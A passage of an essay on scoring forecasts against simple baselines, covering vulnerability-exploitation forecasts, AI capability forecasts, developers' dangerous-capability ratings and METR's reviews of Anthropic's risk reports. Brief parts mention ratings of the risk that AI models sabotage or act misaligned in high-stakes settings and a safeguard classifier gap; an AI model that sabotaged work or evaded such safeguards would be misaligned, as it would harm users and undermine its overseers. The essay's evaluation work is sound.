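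The ranking score resembles the area under the precision–recall curve. *Precision* is the share of flagged flaws that attackers went on to exploit, and *recall* is the share of exploited flaws that the tool flagged. Raising the threshold for flagging usually improves precision and reduces recall, and the curve shows both at every threshold. Like the AUC, the ranking score depends only on the order of the tool's scores, so it does not measure calibration.

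Empirical Security's *Probability and Prediction* describes a reliability diagram for EPSS version 4 that covers more than 250,000 flaws. This is the right check of calibration, and the essay argues well against judging EPSS by single flaws it "missed". But neither the essay nor the version 5 announcement gives a Brier score or Brier skill score, and without a figure, "improved" calibration is hard to compare with other results.

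### EPSS against simpler rules

Accuracy is as useless for judging vulnerability forecasts as it was for judging Finley's tornado forecasts. VulnCheck finds evidence of exploitation for about 1.4% of flaws. At that rate, attackers would exploit 140 of 10,000 flaws. A tool that flagged 200 flaws, 100 of which were exploited, would have a precision of 50% and a recall of 71%, which would delight most security teams. Its 100 false alarms and 40 missed flaws would add up to 140 errors. Predicting "never exploited" for every flaw would also produce 140 errors, so both methods would be 98.6% accurate.

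A constant base rate is a better baseline, but choosing the rate is difficult when the number of published flaws grows so quickly. VulnCheck's rate has stayed stable at 1.4% while the total has doubled, but the rate for Microsoft's products has fallen sharply. KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026) counted 5,552 flaws by the end of November, 4.7 times the 2025 figure, but only 21 exploited ones, compared with 23 in 2025. The exploited share fell from about 1.9% to 0.4%, so a forecast using last year's rate would now be about five times too high. Some of the newest flaws may still be exploited, however, because VulnCheck found that the median time from publication to exploitation was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025.

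Many organisations instead use severity scores, which rate how much damage a flaw could do on a scale from 0 to 10. A common rule is to fix everything rated 7 or above. Empirical Security says this can mean acting on more than half of all published flaws. If attackers exploit one flaw in 40, a rule that selects more than half of all flaws cannot have a precision above 5%, even if it catches every exploited flaw.

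Severity ratings help somewhat in predicting which flaws attackers will use. According to Zero Day Clock, attackers use about 2.7% of critical flaws (rated 9 or above) within 90 days of publication, compared with 0.9% of those rated high. But 61% of the attacked flaws were rated below critical, so a team that fixed only critical flaws would have a recall of 39% and a precision of about 2.7%.

Those figures also show that a Brier skill score may give little credit for useful information about rare events. If a tenth of all flaws were critical, a critical flaw would be almost six times as likely to be attacked as any other. Yet a forecaster who gave each group its correct rate would have a skill score of only +0.007 against the overall base rate, because even critical flaws usually escape attack. It therefore makes sense to report precision and recall alongside the Brier score.

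Lists of known exploited flaws are another simple alternative. The best known comes from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which adds a flaw after finding evidence that attackers have used it. Gamblin counted 1,587 entries at the start of May. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reports evidence of about 12,000 flaws exploited every month. If that is right, CISA's list could have a recall of at most 13% as a forecast of the next month's attacks. It is still an excellent place to start patching because attacks on the flaws it contains are well documented, but it leaves out flaws that attackers have not yet used.

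A stronger version of this baseline would use EPSS's own outcome data to predict that flaws attacked last month will be attacked again. Most of the 12,000 must be repeats, since 12,000 newly exploited flaws every month would soon exceed the total number of exploited flaws in the catalogue. Zero Day Clock's chart for the first week of September shows attackers still trying flaws published in 2017 and 2018. EPSS could score well by ranking such flaws at the top, even if it had little skill at predicting which flaws will be attacked for the first time.

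### Deciding whether attackers exploited a flaw

EPSS's record depends on who is looking for attacks. Sources disagree so much on the number of exploited flaws that they are effectively measuring different events:

| Source | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | Additions to its list, 1 January to 27 November 2026 | 324 |
| Google | Flaws disclosed and exploited, January to August 2026 | 141 |
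| Zero Day Clock | First listings across several catalogues, eight months of 2026 | 674 |
| VulnCheck | 2026 entries in its own catalogue, by mid-November | 1,363 |
| Empirical Security | Flaws with any evidence of exploitation in a month | About 12,000 |

Empirical Security's figures for exploited flaws are hard to reconcile. The company wrote in its version 5 announcement that attackers ever exploit only about one in 40 published flaws. That would be about 8,000 of the 318,000 flaws that version 5 scores, fewer than the 12,000 the company had reported for a single month. The definition or the data must have changed between the two reports.

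A good forecast could look very inaccurate if it is scored against the wrong source. If EPSS is calibrated to 12,000 exploited flaws a month, its probabilities should add up to roughly that number. CISA adds about 30 flaws a month to its list. Scored against those new entries, EPSS would appear to overestimate by a factor of 400, mainly because CISA lists each flaw once while EPSS counts continuing attacks.

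The date CISA lists a flaw is also a poor guide to when it was attacked. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) found that 42 of CISA's 324 additions had CVE numbers from 2023 or earlier, and that CISA added ten flaws on one day in November. Attackers might have exploited a flaw within an EPSS window, months before CISA listed it.

Many attacks are never recorded. Zero Day Clock gets some of its data from honeypots, decoy systems that log attempts to break in. These have logged attacks on only a quarter of the flaws in known-exploited lists. The share is 45% for flaws in network devices, 2% for those in operating systems and zero for those in Apple products. A model trained only on such data would rate Apple flaws as safe, and testing it on the same data would not reveal the error.

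Undetected attacks can have a large effect on a forecast. Suppose an operating-system flaw has a 10% chance of exploitation, and sensors detect 2% of such attacks. A model calibrated to the sensor data would forecast 0.2%. Scored against the sensor data, an expert who correctly said 10% would do worse than the model. EPSS predicts *observed* exploitation, so scoring it this way is consistent, but a hospital deciding whether to patch also cares about unobserved attacks.

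Circular data could add to the problem. If one threat-intelligence feed supplies both an input to the model and the outcome used to test it, the model may partly be predicting information already in its input. Scores can also affect which attacks are detected. Security companies have limited staff to write the rules that detect attacks on a particular flaw, and if they start with flaws that have high EPSS scores, they will find more attacks on those flaws. High scores can also lead to fewer attacks, when defenders patch those flaws before attackers reach them.

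Gamblin's claim that the extra CVEs add little work for defenders is an example of this circularity. He calls a flaw "actionable" if it is on CISA's list or has an EPSS score above 10%. By that definition, he expected only 47 of GitHub's 7,773 new flaws from May to December to be actionable, and 22 of VulnCheck's 3,027. But a low EPSS score is itself a forecast that attackers are unlikely to exploit a flaw, so it can't be used as evidence that they didn't exploit it.

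The forecasters could have tested the same idea against later attacks. In June, Help Net Security, reporting on FIRST's update, told teams patching live systems to expect a steady load through the end of 2026. From August to 27 November, CISA added 152 flaws to its list of exploited flaws, compared with 72 in the same period of 2025. Additions rose less than published CVEs, which in September were more than three times the previous September's count. The number of exploited Microsoft flaws stayed flat. If the forecasters had given a number for "steady" and named a list, it would have been clear which of these results counted.

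### Calculating the missing skill score

Anyone with suitable outcome data could compute a Brier skill score for EPSS, because its daily scores are free to download. The steps are:

1. Save the score of every published flaw on one day.
2. Choose the source of exploitation data in advance, and exclude any feed that also supplies the model's inputs if possible.
3. After 30 days, record 1 for each flaw that attackers were seen exploiting in that period and 0 for the others.
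4. Compute the Brier skill score against each baseline, using baseline rates learned from earlier months.

A hypothetical example shows why the second baseline matters. Suppose that, of 100,000 flaws, attackers exploited 2,000 last month and exploit 2,500 in the next 30 days. Those 2,500 include 1,800 of last month's 2,000 and 700 of the other 98,000. The "last month's list" rule assigns a 90% chance of exploitation to each flaw exploited last month and 0.7% to each of the others, the same rates seen in earlier months.

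| Forecast | Brier score | Skill against constant 2.5% | Skill against last month's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 2.5% | 0.0244 | 0 | −1.79 |
| Last month's list | 0.0088 | +0.64 | 0 |
| Prediction model | 0.0080 | +0.67 | +0.09 |

The model scores much better than the constant rate, but the list does nearly as well, so the model's contribution is the much smaller gain in the last column. That gain might still be very valuable if it came from the 700 newly exploited flaws, because defenders already know about most of the others. The scorer should therefore report a separate skill score for flaws with no previous sign of exploitation, along with precision and recall at a fixed number of patches.

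One month of data would not be enough for a test, even with 100,000 flaws, because a single criminal group or a new scanning tool can start attacks on hundreds of flaws at once, and a change in the sensors can affect thousands. Twelve separate 30-day windows give a better idea of how much the result varies. Each version of EPSS needs its own record.

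## Testing forecasts and ratings of AI capability

Attackers and researchers produce thousands of scorable outcomes a month, but even a busy AI developer releases only a handful of major models a year, so records of capability forecasts are short. They include some direct comparisons between experts and simple rules, in which the experts have rarely done clearly better.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, 169 domain experts and superforecasters entered the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be resolved. Those 38 questions cover AI, nuclear and biological weapons, and climate technology. Individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median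 of all the forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individual forecasters. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

Many of the 38 questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly, and simple rules suit such questions. AI, however, advanced quickly, and the forecasters underestimated its progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results on three language-model benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

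| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Over many benchmarks, a calibrated forecaster should give an average probability of about 50% to scores at least as high as the actual ones. On these four benchmarks, the average was 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts. Four misses in one direction are weaker evidence than four independent misses would be, because the same rapid progress in language models probably caused all of them. The forecasters greatly overestimated progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The comparison with trends covers all 38 questions, so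 it doesn't show whether a trend would have beaten the experts on AI alone.

In the tournament, forecasters' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so their track records give no reason to favor either the optimists or the pessimists about catastrophe.

### What Metaculus beat in 2023

In 2023 Metaculus analysed 64 settled yes-or-no questions about AI. Its community forecast, a median of users' forecasts averaged over time, had a Brier score of 0.207. Critics had called the site's performance on such questions "near chance", citing a score of 0.237 on a smaller set. Metaculus replied that always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The community forecast's skill score against that baseline is +0.17. A second forecast, which gives more weight to users with good records, had a Brier score of 0.182 and a skill score of +0.27.

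Both sides were arguing about a coin flip, which is the wrong baseline. Always stating a base rate of b scores b(1 − b), and this equals 0.207 when b is about 29% or 71%. If 18 or fewer of the 64 events happened, or 46 or more, someone who stated that share every time would have beaten the community. The analysis has no base-rate baseline, so a score of 0.207 is compatible with either modest skill or none. (A fair base rate would come from earlier questions.)

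Metaculus also ran a simulation that assumed the community's probabilities were exactly right, and the score was still worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. This is a good answer to the claim that the community was poorly calibrated, but it doesn't show that the community's forecasts were skilful.

On 88 questions about quantities, the community had a continuous ranked probability score of 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that spread its probability evenly over the permitted range. The skill score is +0.44, but the even spread has the same weakness as the coin flip. The question writer chooses the range, and a wide range makes the baseline easy to beat.

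Questions in a forecasting record settle at different times. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned 111 AI questions from Metaculus in 2019. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 had clear outcomes by June 2023. A question such as "Will this happen by 2027?" can settle early only if the answer is yes. Until the deadlines pass, scoring questions as they settle will favour people who expected fast progress.

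### Forecasts for 2025

AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* describes a survey that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, and the survey's organisers later published the outcomes. The table adds a no-change baseline, which repeats the best figure available while the survey was open.

| Quantity | Starting value | Median forecast | End of 2025 | Skill against no change |
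|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 62% | 88% | 80.9% | +0.62 |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 45% | 62% | 82% | +0.46 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +0.74 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.96 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | +0.44 |
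| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | −6.9 |

The respondents beat the no-change rule on every benchmark, but that was easy in a year when all the scores rose. A rule predicting that each score would close half its gap to 100% in a year would have had a total error of 41 points across the four percentage scores, compared with 40 for the survey. Because this rule was chosen in hindsight, it cannot show that the respondents lacked skill, but it does show that someone who knew little about AI might have matched them.

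Timing also helped make the FrontierMath forecast nearly perfect. The best score was 2% when the survey opened, but while people were still answering, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24%. The median forecast from before the announcement was below 24%, so o3 had passed it before 2025 began.

The revenue forecasts can be compared with a trend, because the survey gave respondents some past figures. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate had grown from $1.6 billion in December 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024, a factor of 2.25 in eight months. Applying the same growth to the combined $4.7 billion for another 16 months gives about $24 billion. That is $6.6 billion too low, while the median forecast was $14.4 billion too low, so the survey's skill score against the trend is about −1.2. Epoch AI suspects that many respondents assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, which is slower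 than the growth shown in the survey. It also suggests that respondents missed by so much on Cybench partly because they did not extend the existing trend.

The survey included forecasts of OpenAI's risk ratings. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity level from low to medium, and 65% for the same change in model autonomy. Both changes happened. Respondents gave only a 30% chance that the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would rise from medium to high. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework that defined these levels, and AI Digest announced that the question could no longer be resolved. Epoch AI later counted it as a yes. The average Brier score is 0.14 without that question and 0.26 with it, so how accurate these forecasters appear depends mostly on a decision made after the definitions changed.

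### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of AI scientists, industry figures, policy researchers and superforecasters. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the experts' median forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, as 14% in 2026 and 33% by 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, years earlier than the experts' median forecast. To test whether extrapolating a trend would have been more accurate, a scorer would need to extend the benchmark's earlier scores using only the data available on the survey date.

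In spring 2026 the panel again answered a question about how much AI will have changed society by 2040, on a ten-level scale. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), superforecasters who answered both times raised their average by 0.39 levels and experts by 0.20. Superforecasters had also underestimated AI more than experts had in the 2022 tournament, so they may be correcting a real bias, but the revision alone doesn't show that their new forecasts are more accurate. Another question asks when more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists, which means the forecasters help to judge their own forecasts. The median answer was 2050.

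### METR's trend as a forecast

The best-known trend in the field comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the time a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025, METR put the leading model's horizon at about 50 minutes and estimated that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

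Extending that trend by 11 months gives about two and a half hours for February 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that month, is almost 12 hours. The trend forecast was nearly five times too low, though a no-change forecast would have been 14 times too low. METR also revised its method in January 2026, so the revision may account for part of the error.

*METR Time Horizons* argues that horizons now grow tenfold a year, which means doubling every 3.6 months. The estimates are too noisy to show which rate is right from only a few models. METR put the horizon of GPT-5.3-Codex at six and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.6 is also from February 2026, but its estimate differs by a factor of 1.8, which is as much as horizons grow in half a year if they double every seven months.

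The accuracy of the trend also depends on the success rate used to define the horizon. For GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes at a 50% success rate and 55 minutes at 80%. Two months of growth at the old rate would raise these to 8 hours at 50% and 67 minutes at 80%. The estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 12 hours and 70 minutes respectively, so the trend was a third too low at 50% and almost exact at 80%.

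The expert panel forecast METR's horizon in the spring 2026 survey. Scoring those forecasts against both doubling times would directly test the experts against a trend.

A back-test applies a rule to past data while hiding what came next. The tester should also choose the shape of the trend using only the earlier data, because shapes that fit the past about equally well can give very different forecasts. In its study of whether AI progress has sped up, Epoch AI compared seven shapes, including a single straight line, a line with a bend and several accelerating curves.

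### Where simple rules break

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) introduced a reasoning test of the same name, made up of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. At launch, humans could solve every puzzle environment, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

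A persistence forecast would have been wrong by about 70 points or more. The test was too new to have a trend to extend, and a short history would hardly have helped. Suppose a model had scored 0.6% in March and an earlier one had scored 0.3% three months before. Doubling every three months would give about 4% by November. If the earlier score had been 0.1%, extending the growth rate in the same way would give 71%. When scores are this close to zero, one or two lucky answers can account for the difference between these forecasts.

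Beating a no-change forecast on such a benchmark is weak evidence of skill. A forecaster who predicted 30% would have been 40 points too low on the standard setup, but would still have a skill score of +0.42 against a no-change forecast of 1%. On the adapted setup, the skill score would be +0.29. If the outcome rule specified only "the best score on ARC-AGI-3", people could argue over which setup's score counts.

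A more useful baseline for a new test is a base rate taken from other tests. The scorer could take benchmarks on which leading models scored under 5%, find the share on which scores passed 50% within eight months, and use that share as the probability. The list of benchmarks needs to be fixed in advance and include those on which progress stalled, since people tend to remember the sudden jumps. Simple rules become accurate again once models reach the top score, but this accuracy doesn't show forecasting skill, because a no-change forecast for a benchmark at 100% will be right nearly every time.

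### Scoring ordered levels

Developers usually rate dangerous capability in levels, such as "High" and "Critical". The *ranked probability score* suits forecasts of these because it takes their order into account. For each level k except the top one, the scorer takes the stated probability that the result will be k or lower, subtracts 1 if that turns out to be true and 0 if not, and squares the difference. The score is the sum:

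**RPS = Σ (Fₖ − Oₖ)²**

Here Fₖ is the stated probability and Oₖ is the outcome. Lower scores are better. Suppose an assessor gives a new model a 70% chance of being below High, 25% of High and 5% of Critical. A "same as the last model" baseline, calculated from how often ratings have changed before, gives 85%, 12% and 3%. Later testing finds that the model is High.

| | Assessor | Baseline | Outcome |
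|---|---|---|---|
| Below High | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0 |
| High or lower | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Ranked probability score | 0.4925 | 0.7234 | |

The assessor's score is 0.70² + 0.05² = 0.4925 and the baseline's is 0.85² + 0.03² = 0.7234. The skill score is 1 − 0.4925 ÷ 0.7234, or +0.32.

An ordinary Brier score summed over the three levels would ignore their order. If a model turned out to be Critical, confident forecasts of High and of "below High" would each receive a penalty of 2. The ranked probability score would give the High forecast a penalty of 1 and the "below High" forecast a penalty of 2, because High is closer to Critical.

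A single case can't show whether the assessor is better than the baseline. If the model had been below High, the assessor would have scored 0.0925 and the baseline 0.0234, for a skill score of about −3. Over many models, none of them Critical, this assessor would beat the baseline on average only if more than about 23% were High. If 30% were High, as the assessor forecast, the average gain would be 0.021 with a standard deviation of 0.137. A paired test would then need about 340 independent models, far more than any developer releases in a year, to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain.

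### What happened to developers' ratings

None of the ratings below came with probabilities, so no one can compute a ranked probability score from them. They can still be compared with later ratings and outside reviews.

| Rating | What followed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026: "very low" catastrophic risk from models automating research | METR found the evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion |
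| Anthropic, earlier reports: "very low" risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings | Anthropic said "low" in August 2026 |
| Anthropic, earlier reports: risk from known chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic raised the rating after finding a gap in its safeguards |
| OpenAI, August 2026: could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra | OpenAI rated Astra Critical 25 days later |
| Anthropic, August 2026: AI had not yet doubled the pace of research | METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the warning threshold |
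| Anthropic, November 2026: met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on expectation | No outcome yet |

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary with the same name as the report it discusses, describes the two rating changes in Anthropic's August report. The change to the chemical and biological rating was a correction. Anthropic had discovered that one of its classifiers, the automated filters that catch dangerous requests, had left a gap for eleven months, so the earlier rating was based on more protection than existed. The misalignment rating rose from "very low" to "low" in a report that covered newer models, and both ratings may have been right for the models they covered. Counting every increase as a mistake would therefore measure progress in AI as well as any bias in the ratings.

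Sometimes a developer extends a rating to models it has not yet built. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 "very low but not negligible" and applied that rating to future models within certain limits. This made the rating a forecast, but scoring it would require a probability and a rule for deciding whether it came true.

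No developer later lowered any of the ratings in the table. That is weak evidence that developers underrate danger, because overrated danger is harder to discover. Developers may assign a high level as a precaution, and they have little reason to run a test that might show they were too careful. The last rating is the most likely to prove too high, because Anthropic based it on progress it had not yet seen.

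### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside reviews come closest to an independent check on these ratings. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February claim that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

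METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A scorer who looked only at outcomes would mark the rating correct and miss that the argument for it was poor.

The August report caused a sharper disagreement. Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). METR saw a private version, in which the central estimate of the speedup was just below two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's main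 indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but METR thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic publicly stated an uncertain estimate as a plain "not yet", much as Finley turned a 28% chance into a tornado alarm. If the rate had in fact reached two, and the company had privately put the chance of that at, say, 40%, stating 40% would have earned a Brier score of 0.36, compared with 1 for "not yet" read as 0%.

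METR then made its own estimate. Over 11 weeks it studied internal records and interviewed about 15 employees, but it did not try out the unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main calculation used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores, and gave a speedup factor of 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and that adding other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

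An acceleration factor is a comparison with a baseline, and that baseline may be too easy to beat. Brinsa reports that Anthropic had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which could make later progress look faster by contrast. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. But METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check this judgement.

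Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, offers a cross-check on estimates of how much AI boosts researchers' labour. Because progress also comes from more computing power, doubling its overall pace might require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally and only labour is boosted, the boost must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about four to nine times. Cotra raises this to around ten because new ideas get harder to find. In an informal poll, Anthropic staff put their own speed-up at about twelve times. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because squaring magnifies any error. If algorithms improved 1.5 to 4 times as fast, the formula would give a boost of about 2 to 16 times before the final adjustment.

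### Did anyone forecast the acceleration?

METR's finding also provides a back-test. If the factor was 1.9, a straight line fitted to Anthropic's progress up to October 2025 would have predicted only 53% of the following year's gain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If that forecast referred to the same quantity, it was better than the straight line's 1.0, with a skill score between +0.17 and +0.33, but still much too low. One expert's forecast of a single uncertain outcome also cannot establish skill.

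The same figures give three simple baselines for the next year: progress returns to the old rate, stays at 1.9 times that rate, or speeds up by the same factor again, to about 3.6 times the old rate. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Anyone forecasting Anthropic's progress for 2027 should register all three baselines now, because one of them will seem obvious in hindsight.

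### Can any developer claim skill?

Early in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Either an expected or an observed doubling of progress meets the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in its amended S-1, a filing for its stock-market listing, that it had met the threshold based on expected progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

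The announcement may well have been right to trigger a response, but it gave no probability or date for the doubling. If METR's factor of two is correct, Anthropic was late. If the factor of 1.4 is closer, the company was forecasting something that had not yet happened, and the forecast can be checked against later models. To choose between these readings, a scorer would need to know which models to include and which period to treat as normal.

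None of the six ratings in the table can be scored as written. Anthropic's August claim comes closest because it includes a number, but it has no rule for judging the outcome, and METR's estimates range from well below two to well above it. OpenAI's own judgement is the only basis for saying that its warning about Astra came true. Without scorable cases, neither a developer nor its critics can claim to have shown whether the developer is skilled at rating dangerous capabilities.

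## When an assessor should abstain

An assessor who has shown no skill at some kind of forecast can decline to make it and let the baseline stand. Meteorologists have done this for decades. Each month, the US Climate Prediction Center publishes maps that forecast whether coming seasons will be warmer than normal, near normal or colder than normal. Each category covers a third of the seasons in a past reference period. Where the forecasters see no usable signal, they mark the area "equal chances", which gives each category a probability of one third.

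### "Equal chances"

Van den Dool (2012) explains in *Notes About CPC Seasonal Prediction* that the rule follows from squared error. A forecaster with little skill gets the smallest expected error by staying close to the usual frequencies. In 2012 the Climate Prediction Center coloured an area warm or cold only if the probability of that category reached 40% somewhere within it. Leaving an area uncoloured sacrifices little skill there, because a forecaster who correctly gives probabilities of 40%, 33% and 27% has a Brier skill score of only about +0.013 against equal chances, and weaker signals score even lower.

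The Center grades its maps with the Heidke skill score:

**100 × (H − E) ÷ (T − E)**

Here T is the number of grid squares, H is the number in which the category forecast as most likely occurred, and E is the number of hits expected from random guessing, which is T ÷ 3. Random guessing scores 0 and a perfect map scores 100. *Seasonal Verification Part 2*, a post on the US government's Climate.gov site, describes two ways to handle the equal-chances areas. The scorer can leave them out, or count each as a third of a hit. The second score equals the first multiplied by *coverage*, the share of the area where the Center made a forecast. These 2026 results come from the Climate Prediction Center's *Contiguous U.S. Gridded Seasonal Verifications* and its *Alaska Seasonal Forecast Verification*:

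| Forecast | Coverage | Skill without equal-chances areas | Skill with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contiguous US temperature, May–July | 87% | 50.0 | 43.3 |
| Contiguous US precipitation, May–July | 41% | 17.2 | 7.1 |
| Alaska temperature, April–June | 47% | −23.6 | −11.1 |
| Alaska precipitation, April–June | 35% | 80.9 | 28.7 |

The Center's Alaska precipitation forecast was excellent where it made one, but it covered only about a third of the state. Someone who saw only the 80.9 would badly overestimate how much Alaskans could learn from the map. The choice of score also affects how forecasters behave, because they do best under the first score by forecasting only where they are most confident, and under the second by forecasting wherever they see any signal.

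*Evaluating CPC's Operational Seasonal Temperature Forecasts* (Baxter, 2016) compares the Climate Prediction Center's record from 1995 to 2016 with a rule that always forecasts "warm". Over the whole map, the Center scored 13.01 and was right about 42% of the time, while the rule scored 21.33 and was right about 48% of the time. The Center's official performance measure left out the areas where it gave equal chances to each outcome, which raised its score to 24.36. Comparing that score with the rule's 21.33 would be unfair, because the rule was scored on all areas. But Baxter cites Peng et al. (2012), who counted only the areas with forecasts and still found that the average of the last ten years beat the Center.

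Baxter concluded that the Center was not capturing the warming trend, and proposed dropping "equal chances" from the temperature maps. The comparison counts hits and ignores probabilities, so it doesn't show that "warm" was a good forecast in every sense. A forecast of certain warmth would have been wrong more than half the time. But the comparison does show a weakness of abstaining, because "equal chances" was itself a forecast, based on the climate of earlier decades, and it was wrong once nearly half of all seasons were warm. The Center has kept the category, though it covered only 13% of the contiguous US in the temperature forecast for May–July 2026.

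### When abstaining improves the score

If the true probability of an event is q, stating p adds (p − q)² to the expected Brier score, and stating the baseline b adds (b − q)². The assessor therefore does better in expectation only when q is closer to p than to b. If the base rate is 14%, an assessor who says 80% does better only if the true probability is above 47%, the midpoint between the two, and one who says 30% does better only if it is above 22%.

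Nobody knows q for a single case, so the assessor has to rely on f, the observed frequency for past forecasts of the same kind. The assessor should abstain from a class of forecasts if f is nearer to b than to p, which is the same test as on the reliability diagram.

In the earlier example of 200 AI models, the 30% forecasts came true 20% of the time and the 80% forecasts came true 40% of the time. Both fail this test. Replacing them with the 14% base rate raises the skill score from −0.09 to +0.04, and this positive score comes entirely from the accurate 5% forecasts.

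Recalibrating the 80% forecasts instead of abstaining gives +0.13. Abstaining removes the alarms' overconfidence but also discards the information in them. The 30 models with 80% forecasts would be listed at 14%, like any other model, even though 12 of them failed. An assessor should therefore recalibrate first, and abstain only where the corrected forecast would be no better than the base rate.

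That depends partly on how many past cases there are. A frequency estimated from n independent cases has an expected squared error of f(1 − f) ÷ n, so using it beats using the base rate when

**n > f(1 − f) ÷ (f − b)²**

For the 80% forecasts, this is 0.24 ÷ 0.0676 ≈ 3.6, so four past cases are enough. For the 30% forecasts, it is 0.16 ÷ 0.0036 ≈ 44.4, so the assessor needs 45. An assessor with 20 past forecasts in each class should correct the 80% forecasts and abstain from the 30% forecasts. The formula is only a rough guide because it uses the true f, which the assessor has to estimate from the same few cases, and treats the base rate as known.

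### What to do after an abstention

An assessor who declines to forecast has not settled whether to release the model or add safeguards. Someone still has to decide, and meteorologists analyse such decisions with the *cost–loss model*. Protection costs C whether or not the harm would have occurred, and an unprotected harm causes a loss of L. If the probability of harm is p, doing nothing has an expected loss of pL, so protection is worthwhile when p is greater than C ÷ L. If protection costs 1 and the harm costs 50, the threshold is 2%. (If protection prevents only half of the harms, the threshold doubles to 4%.)

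The threshold determines whether abstaining makes a practical difference. The next table gives the total cost for the 200 models, assuming that protecting one model costs 1 and always works. "Abstaining" means replacing the 30% and 80% forecasts with 14%.

| Loss per unprotected failure | Threshold | 14% for every model | Forecasts as stated | Abstaining | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
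| 50 | 2% | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 10 | 10% | 200 | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| 4 | 25% | 112 | 104 | 112 | 94 |

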